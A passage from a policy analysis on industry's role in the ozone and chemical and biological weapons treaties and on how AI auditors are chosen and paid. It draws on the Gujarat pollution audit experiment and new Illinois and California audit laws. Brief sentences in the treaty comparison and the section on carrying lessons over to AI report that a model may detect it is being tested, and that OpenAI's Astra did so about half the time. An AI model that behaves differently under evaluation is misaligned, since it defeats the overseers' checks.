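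In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs, and DuPont helped found a lobby group of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Pressure for new limits soon faded because the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in regulation. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, after spending about $70 million on it in the late 1970s.

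### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone losses. They advised holding output at its current level, and senior managers accepted the advice. DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

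DuPont said it had followed the science. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. This explanation fits 1988 better than 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that the arguments for controlling CFCs still rested on unproven theories during the talks, and that most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly. DuPont's scientists did have one new reason for concern, because CFC use in refrigeration and foams had grown by more than its use in aerosols had fallen. But their models and assumptions were similar to those in a report from the year before.

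Fear of a national law explains the timing better. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up, and one of the two DuPont scientists thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Like the aerosol ban, a law that applied only in the United States would have left European rivals free to take DuPont's customers. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", as quoted in Greenpeace's hostile history of the company, *Du Pont*. DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

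DuPont also had a financial reason to support restrictions on CFCs. The two most common CFCs earned little, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition, because they were harder to make. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Smith (1998) also concludes that DuPont's strategy put shareholders first.

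Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found evidence against some writers' claim that the industry already had its substitutes when it endorsed the treaty. Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate molecules, and compared them with counts for molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 percent under a more cautious method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed, but they rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

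That is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it doesn't rule out the profit motive, because DuPont could expect to beat its competitors to substitutes when work on them had hardly started. The most likely explanation combines the two commercial ones. The threat of a national law meant DuPont couldn't count on the existing rules lasting, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a treaty tolerable. DuPont still wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA proposed ten.

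The new market turned out smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, which removed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, and governments meeting in London that June agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Dugoua argues that the modest first treaty made these tougher limits possible, because it forced companies to invent alternatives, which lowered the cost of further cuts. Falkner emphasises that governments depended on the producers to tell them how fast a phase-out could go, because they never seriously considered running their own research programmes.

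In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen producers also set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes, while competing to sell them. American competition law gives AI developers similar freedom to do joint safety testing.

### Industry in the negotiating room

Benedick told the Senate that the European Community based its position largely on data from a few companies, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, and that executives often sat on official delegations. His team once found an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. He was describing his opponents, but a detail as specific as the letterhead would be hard to dismiss.

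American companies had close access too. Robert Reinstein negotiated the trade provisions for the United States. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' memories, he recalled that chemical industry representatives sometimes sat right behind him. During the 1990 talks, someone proposed controlling two forms of the same solvent. The representatives told him that one did not affect ozone and should be left out. Reinstein, a former chemistry teacher, valued such answers, and they may well have been correct. A negotiator with less training in chemistry would have had to take them on trust, as the drafters of Europe's code of practice often had to with answers from AI companies.

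The longest dispute was over whether to limit production or consumption. Few voters would ever read the definition of what was limited, but it decided which companies would have chemicals to sell. European negotiators wanted to limit only production. Their factories exported about 40 percent of what they made, so as the limit shrank they could have kept supplying customers at home by cutting exports, leaving importing countries short. The United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner and beer, Reinstein and a European counterpart agreed to limit both. They then asked a Swedish delegate to propose it because their instructions barred both of them from doing so.

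### The ban on trade with outsiders

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have gone on making cheap refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to countries whose own manufacturers had switched to dearer substitutes. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's original text on trade, dealt with this in stages:

1. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members.
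2. Within three years, they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A ban on importing those products from non-members would follow.
3. Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics.

A non-member was exempt from these bans if a meeting of the members found that it was obeying the limits anyway. Reinstein said that trade law required this exception and that it only mattered for Colombia.

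An invented example shows how such a ban changes the decision to join. Suppose a country earns $60 million a year from exporting refrigerators, and switching to substitutes would cost it $20 million a year. Without a trade ban, it saves the $20 million by staying out, whatever other countries do. With a ban, it also loses its sales to members. If members buy a quarter of its exports, it loses $15 million and is still better off staying out, but if they buy half, it loses $30 million and is better off joining. Joining becomes the better choice once members buy more than a third of its exports, and each country that joins raises that share for those still outside. It therefore mattered that the United States and the European Community, with their huge markets, were in the treaty from the start.

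Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because carrying it out would have helped the countries that did so, by keeping production from moving to places without limits. More severe threats are usually less believable, since a harsh sanction also hurts the country imposing it. After experts found it impractical, members dropped the idea of restricting products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them.

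The treaty offered rewards as well as penalties. Developing countries were given ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to cover their costs. Richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion of this money by July 2007. Eventually, 197 parties ratified the treaty. Barrett also warns that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable": ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes.

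### Chemical manufacturers and the weapons ban

Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after twelve years of negotiation. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons, and it affects ordinary businesses because many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the example of ballpoint pen makers, since some ink solvents can also be used to make mustard gas. Companies that handled listed chemicals would have to report on them and admit international inspectors. They worried most about losing trade secrets and legal liability.

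The American chemical industry dealt with these risks by helping to write the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*, an alert in favour of the treaty, says that companies helped to draft the reporting and inspection procedures and the protections for confidential information, and independently tested the procedures. Governments also held trials. A list of negotiating papers from the Conference on Disarmament, where countries drafted the convention, includes Spain's 1992 report on a trial "challenge" inspection, the kind that follows an accusation by another country. In a trial, plant managers can learn what inspectors need to see, and drafters can learn which requests would expose a secret, before the rules bind anyone.

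The convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* states that this annex has the same legal force as the main text. A company worried about a leak could therefore point to a binding duty instead of relying on an inspector's discretion.

By 1997, when the US Senate was deciding whether to approve the convention, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) was campaigning for it. The association called the inspection rules "reasonable and manageable" and said the treaty protected "vital commercial interests". Its members had reason to agree, since the ban did not cover the products they sold. Only about 140 American companies were likely to face routine inspections and the heavier reporting duties, and many of them belonged to the CMA and had helped to shape those duties. The convention also restricts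 trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters risked losing customers if the Senate did not approve it.

Smaller firms complained about the treaty's burden while the CMA, the association of large firms, supported it, as Peltzman's account of regulation would predict. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a Senate hearing in April 1997, lists the CMA's president as a witness alongside the head of the United States Business and Industrial Council and the owner of a manufacturing company in California.

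The Senate approved the convention that month, but despite industry's support, the United States was late in declaring its industrial sites. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that European countries therefore received close to 60 percent of industry inspections in 1998. European governments protested, and companies might do the same under an AI agreement if evaluators inspected them but not their competitors.

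### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no formal system for checking that countries comply. By the late 1990s, its members were negotiating a protocol to add one. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) describes the protocol, under which governments would declare relevant sites, including some belonging to drug and biotechnology companies. Inspectors would routinely visit declared sites and make further visits to clear up puzzling declarations. They could also investigate suspected violations.

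The main association of American drug companies accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. It objected to visits when no one had alleged a violation, because it thought they would risk trade secrets and companies' reputations for little benefit. Seachrist, reporting for the trade publication BioWorld, describes the industry's objection that some proposals would have required a site to declare its exact number of fermenters, the vessels in which microbes grow, although that number could change daily. Industry officials also said that a weapons maker with advance notice of a visit could simply flush its equipment with bleach.

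The Harvard Sussex Program (2001), a research group on chemical and biological weapons, explained that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less certain that it could hide a weapons programme. Supporters of the protocol were aiming for this uncertainty and did not expect visits to catch anyone in the act. The bleach argument is weaker against that aim, because a violator would have to prepare for every visit and keep its records consistent with its declarations.

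On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. According to a U.S. State Department report (2001), his main reasons were that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also objected that it did too little to protect work on defences against germ weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that he said the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The talks broke up on 18 August, when the negotiators could not agree on a final report.

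Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. Business secrets were among his stated reasons, so the industry's concerns clearly had some influence. But his government rejected the text whatever changes others offered, so better protection of trade secrets would probably not have changed its decision. Before the announcement, an Arms Control Association article had blamed an administration with a "demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties". That was an opponent's judgement, but it fits Mahley's refusal to negotiate further.

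The companies' influence was probably less direct. For years they had insisted on "managed access", which lets a site's owner limit what inspectors can see. Each limit weakened the inspections, and Mahley then rejected them partly for being weak. The Acronym Institute reported that he also argued that stronger measures would only increase the risk to legitimate activities. Almost no new draft could have met both objections. Officials also share the blame for the industry's distrust, because the State Department had mishandled a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant.

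Opposition from drug companies was not inevitable. CSIS brought together more than a dozen of the industry's senior scientists and managers to plan their own trial inspections, and cited the chemical industry's work on the Chemical Weapons Convention as the example to follow.

### How the three agreements differed

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological weapons protocol |
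|---|---|---|---|
| What companies could lose | A product | Secrets, staff time | Secrets, reputation |
| Substitutes | Costlier chemicals, still in development | Not needed, as civilian products stayed legal | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Trade penalties | Import bans against non-members | Limits on trade in some chemicals with non-members | Export controls still in dispute |
| Protection of secrets | No compulsory licensing of substitutes | Binding annex, tested procedures | Managed access |
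| Voices for the public | Environmental officials, scientists, campaigners | Diplomats, arms control groups | Diplomats, arms control groups |
| Position of the main American industry group | Supported limits from 1986 | Supported ratification | Opposed routine visits |

The public had little direct say in any of the three agreements. Consumers who stopped buying spray cans probably did more to change DuPont's prospects than any campaigner at the ozone talks. Only four environmental groups attended when formal ozone negotiations opened in December 1986. Developing countries were mostly absent too, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem".

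### Where AI is similar and where it is not

The two weapons agreements are the closer parallel for AI audits and disclosure, because companies could keep making their legitimate products but were asked to admit inspectors. AI developers also fear for their secrets, and they could run trial evaluations and negotiate binding confidentiality rules as chemical companies did. This is harder for AI developers because there are so few of them. Details of how one frontier developer trains its models would be extremely valuable to each of its rivals, while a chemical inspector's knowledge of one plant might interest many firms only a little. AI evaluations are also harder to rely on because a model may detect that it is being tested, whereas chemical inspectors can test a sample for a listed substance.

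The ozone treaty is the better comparison for a limit on AI capability because it restricted the product itself. DuPont could offer its customers another chemical that did much the same job. A developer that agrees to slow down has no obvious replacement for the more capable model it would have sold, although some buyers might pay extra for reliability. DuPont also had many other products, such as nylon, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell besides their models. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone treaty's success would carry over to climate change, where the costs of action fall on a few and the benefits are spread widely. The costs and benefits of a limit on frontier AI would be distributed in the same way.

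Dugoua's finding that the ozone treaty led chemical companies to invest in substitutes is more encouraging. If a modest but binding limit similarly led AI developers to invest in safety research, later limits would cost them less. Faster safety research has that effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

AI regulators would have less time, however. The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals that officials could measure by weight, and governments took 33 months to agree on the first major tightening of its controls. Amodei's warning about swarms of agents covered no more than the year ahead. The protocol's members set up standing expert panels to review the science and technology, and an AI agreement would need something similar that could act much faster.

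Trade penalties would also be harder to use for AI. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but they can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Governments could more easily restrict advanced chips or paid access to models. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are also among the largest markets, so a ban by everyone else might not persuade either to join. A country that banned CFC refrigerators protected its own manufacturers, while one that cut itself off from the most capable AI could put most of its businesses at a disadvantage. Under Barrett's reasoning, that makes the threat of a ban less believable.

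AI companies differ from one another, as DuPont and ICI did. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that governments look for the firms that would gain from a rule and bring them into a coalition. DuPont joined such a coalition only when it expected harsher rules at home. American AI developers have less reason to join one as long as Congress cannot pass a safety law.

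## Independent auditors: who chooses and pays them

Under the AI laws that American states have passed so far, auditors usually work for the companies they inspect, whereas weapons inspectors work for governments or international bodies.

Ordinary people have no access to a company's model and could not interpret the test results if they did, so an auditor can inspect it on their behalf. One competent inspection can serve everyone, which avoids part of the problem Olson described. If someone trustworthy has already read a company's safety plan, nobody else needs to spend an hour on it for a benefit worth 30 dollars.

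Auditors represent the public only narrowly, because they can report whether a company kept to a limit, but somebody else decides how strict the limit is. Under California's SB 53, the company writes its own safety plan, so an honest auditor could give a clean report to a company that follows a weak plan.

The auditor also has to want to tell the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in finance, food safety and many other fields the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm". They cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. When Congress reformed American corporate auditing in 2002, three former heads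 of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted it to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not.

An auditor can lose more money by reporting honestly than by lying, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If an unfavourable report would lose it the client, that report would cost it $10 million. Suppose also that a false clean report has a 5 percent chance of exposure, and that exposure would cost the auditor $50 million in other business. The expected cost of lying is then only $2.5 million. Honesty would pay better only if the chance of exposure were above 20 percent.

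If a public body assigns the auditor and pays it the same fee whatever it finds, the auditor loses no money by reporting honestly, and even a 5 percent chance that a false report would be exposed is a reason to tell the truth. The developer could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $2.5 million, or $10 million if the chance of exposure rose to 20 percent.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

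Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

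Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

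The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
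3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, while the average stayed at 45,000.

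Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants that were still under the old rules, so that the economists could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions at the plants.

### What changed

The old system had hidden a great deal of pollution. Auditors under the old rules reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, but the back-checks found 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good. Only 19 percent of the back-checks fell in that range.

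The new rules removed most of the false reports across all the pollutants. The percentages below are approximate because they come from a statistical comparison that adjusts for region.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the fall was not due to more honest firms taking the work under those rules.

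Plants responded to the new rules by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. This was a modest amount compared with the normal variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or power, for plants far above the limit. About one plant in ten had lost its water or power this way in the year before the study.

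The economists introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With higher pay alone, auditors could still invent readings. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. The trial also lasted only two years, which gave auditors and plants little time to find new ways to cheat.

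### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face almost the same incentive problem. A developer that can choose its auditor will tend to prefer one whose reports cause it little trouble, and auditors who want the work will know that. The problem may be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one textile plant as a client could look for another among hundreds, while a firm that specialises in frontier AI might lose a large part of its income if one developer left.

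The remedy is harder to copy because it depended on measurement. The legal limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same equipment could expect similar readings. No such number exists for a model's danger. Two evaluators might choose different tests, or put different amounts of effort into drawing out a dangerous ability, and honestly reach opposite conclusions. If a regulator paid auditors to agree with the back-check, they might all just learn to use the same inadequate test.

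Some parts of an AI audit are easier to check. A second team can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time. It can also repeat a test on the same version of a model if the first team kept good records, as New York's original RAISE bill would have required developers to do. Duflo and colleagues mention another method, from a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant a known flaw in a test version of a model, or remove a document from a company's files, and score auditors on whether they noticed. That would measure how carefully an auditor looks, but not whether it would recognise a danger nobody had thought of.

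Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the day. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model detects that it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra did about half the time. Surprise visits were the remedy for plants, but a model may detect an artificial task even without advance notice. Evaluators would have a better chance of seeing how a model normally behaves if they had access to records of its ordinary use.

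Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified auditors, and an auditor assigned to several developers in turn would learn the secrets of direct rivals. Strict confidentiality rules, like those the chemical industry obtained in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would reduce the risk of leaks. If the pool were too small for random assignment, a public body could still choose the auditor by judgement.

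### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws, but it also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028.

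The developer picks the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The fee cannot depend on the result, which stops the developer from paying a bonus for a clean report but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. The section on audits requires "demonstrated competence" but names no body to license auditors, and it gives the state no say in replacing an auditor.

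Auditors can see everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may make them read documents on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or copies. These limits could protect real secrets, but they would also make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later, or for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

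Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although another clause covers the possibility that they obtain a full one. An Illinois official who suspects that a redaction conceals a violation would need some other way to see the text. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the auditor's report directly.

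The auditor must check whether the company has obeyed the law's main section, which includes following its own safety plan, and must assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because a truthful report could lead to the loss of their electricity. A frontier developer has much less to lose from a truthful report under the Illinois law, though it might lose customers because of bad publicity.

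Latham & Watkins also warns that few firms may qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking now, which is sensible for its clients but means that developers may do much to shape the market for independent auditors.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. A proposal to let the state choose the auditor would be a harder test of OpenAI's support.

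### California regulates the auditors

California took the opposite approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires frontier developers to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the first, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments.

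SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees do not depend on the findings. Every year, the organisations must report their methods, and any changes in funding that bear on their independence, to the agency and the legislature, but they do not have to give the state their findings about individual models.

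An earlier draft, as the California State Assembly described it, would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards for audits and more demanding safety standards. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consult a range of groups and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", but the law does not guarantee them a place in the working groups. The public's advocates therefore have a less secure position than the companies' engineers, as they did in the drafting of Europe's code.

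The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors. From January 2029, only those on it may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Auditors must disclose their qualifications and methods to register, and the state says explicitly that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

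AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on auditor independence of any of these laws. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to build, or work they had significant responsibility for as an employee of the company in the past 12 months. They also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text dropped that ban, so an auditor can start discussing a job with the company the day after finishing a favourable report.

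The Business Software Alliance (2025), an industry association, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Industry pressure may therefore have contributed to the change, but legislators may also have worried that few experts would become auditors if it meant giving up a year of job offers from the companies most likely to hire them.

The laws and the voluntary plan for embedded evaluators divide the powers over an auditor as follows:

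| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Registration only, from 2029 | No |
| Who selects? | Developer | Company that wants an assessment | Normally the audited company | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer, whatever the result | Company may pay, whatever the result | Company may pay a reasonable fee | No common rule |
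| Who accredits? | No body named | State agency | State agency registers but does not endorse | Nobody |
| Who can dismiss? | Developer, by hiring another | Client can hire another; state can withdraw recognition | Client can hire another; state can remove from register | Developer, unless a contract prevents it |
| What access? | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules | Not specified | Not specified, but the report must state any gaps | Continuing and employee-like |
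| Who sees the report? | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | No duty to publish it | Audited company | No common rule |

None of the four has the central feature of the Gujarat experiment, an outside body that both assigns the auditor and pays it. Illinois could add one fairly easily. Latham & Watkins notes that the state will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The state could charge them for the audits in the same way, then choose and pay the auditors itself.

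### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei proposed and OpenAI also promised to admit, would have the best access of any design in the table. An annual auditor sees a company's records after the event, while embedded evaluators could see a training run while staff can still change it, notice when a team skips a test, and examine models that the company uses internally but has not released. Access to unreleased models matters most for a pacing agreement, because hidden models can undermine it.

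The weakness of embedded evaluators is that their access depends on the developer's promise. The developer can choose evaluators it trusts, set the terms on which they may speak, and end the arrangement if relations worsen. An evaluator who expects this may complain only about serious cases, or only in private. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff also come to depend on the staff's goodwill. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The results from Gujarat are more hopeful, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend every working day with the developer.

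Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who work for a public body and have legal powers, and whom a bank cannot make leave. Embedded evaluators would be in a similar position only if a law let a public body appoint and pay them, required the developer to admit them, and gave them the right to report directly to the regulator. The White House accord does not give them that right.

### Ball's case for competing private bodies

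Dean Ball, who helped word one of the polls on SB 1047, thinks a central regulator would be the wrong remedy. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

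Ball's main political argument is that a single regulator gives every special interest one place to apply pressure. Frontier developers could influence it because they know much more than its officials do. Threatened professions could too, for instance by demanding that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their members' work. Ball thinks these are political disputes that legislatures should settle openly, and that a supposedly technical agency would settle them out of sight. He also asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation.

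He also objects on practical grounds that government agencies adopt new technology slowly, while overseeing AI will probably require using it. Congress may underfund a regulator even when both parties support its work, as he says it has with the bureau that enforces export controls on advanced chips. Companies might also trust a neutral private body with sensitive information more than an agency that could use it against them. New York and Illinois partly address the funding problem by charging developers for the cost of oversight.

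Private bodies that compete for clients may do so by being lenient. Gujarat had dozens of rival auditors, and competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Duflo and colleagues explain that an auditor in such a market gains from a reputation for leniency. Ball's scheme could make that reputation even more valuable, because a developer would be buying protection from lawsuits along with the certificate. If the certifier were too lenient, people harmed by a customer's misuse might have no claim against the developer.

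Ball expects this objection, and his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government would oversee the private bodies, much as the regulator in Gujarat could withdraw an auditor's certificate. That power achieved little in Gujarat until someone began repeating the auditors' measurements. The case for Ball's scheme therefore depends heavily on whether the state would check the certifiers' work. The more expertise and money the state needed to do that, the more it would resemble the regulator Ball wants to avoid.

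His warning about special interests still applies to the Gujarat remedy. In the experiment, researchers assigned the auditors, who were paid from a fund raised for the study. In a permanent scheme, officials would assign and pay the auditors, and companies could lobby those officials to admit friendly auditors or keep fees too low. Random assignment limits the damage, because an official who cannot choose which auditor goes to which company has fewer favours to give. Choosing auditors is also a much narrower power than writing rules for AI, so threatened professions would have less reason to fight over it.

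SB 813 puts part of Ball's idea into practice by letting companies choose to use private verifiers that the state recognises. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the official sponsor, and Ball's paper lists him as a fellow there. But the law gives developers much less than he proposed. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can therefore ask how good the audit was, which gives developers some reason to avoid a verifier known for leniency.

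### Ties that the rules may miss

Bans on shareholdings and result-based fees deal with the simplest conflicts of interest, but other ties are harder to write rules about. Each of the three hypothetical auditors below might honestly describe itself as independent.

The first is a large consulting firm that audits a developer and also earns money by installing that developer's models for other businesses. It owns no shares in the developer, but a damaging report could hurt its sales. Illinois bars a "financial interest in the other party", and a court would have to decide whether a commercial partnership counts. AB 1405 is clearer because it covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. But accountants and accounting firms satisfy that part of the law by following their own profession's standards, and complaints about them are investigated by the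 state's accountancy board instead of the AI agency.

The second is a non-profit that charges developers nothing and relies on donations. It avoids the problem of the paying client, but some of its donors may own part of a developer or want a particular company to win. None of the three laws bans such donations outright. SB 813 comes closest to addressing them, because it requires recognised verifiers to disclose funding changes that bear on their independence. The non-profit may also depend on developers for access to the unreleased models it needs for its research, and developers can withdraw that access.

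The third auditor employs people who used to work for the developer and still have friends there. In a field this small, banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers recent employment, and Illinois requires every audit report to name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure protects less than a ban, since readers can discount a report they distrust but cannot replace it with a better one. Repeating a sample of the work would help with all three auditors because it tests the report itself.

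## Public officials, funded advocates and company trustees

The public also needs someone to argue for it when the rules that auditors check are written. Anyone can try to do this in American federal rulemaking, because an agency that proposes a rule must normally publish it, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Sending a comment costs almost nothing, so many people who would never pay for a lobbyist take part, though their comments seldom change much.

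### Who comments on AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington studied the evidence commenters give federal agencies about AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, but analysed only 2,664 of them.

Tran and colleagues discarded 10,452 comments that were less than two pages long, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much of substance. Individuals had sent at least 8,327 of these, about 61 percent of all comments the agencies received. The researchers also removed copies of campaign letters, such as one in which animators and small-business owners described losing work to AI. Businesses were the largest group left, with 709 comments. The filter makes sense for a study of citations, but readers can learn little from the results about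 most of the people who wrote in.

The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that businesses cited, in comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference |
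| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |

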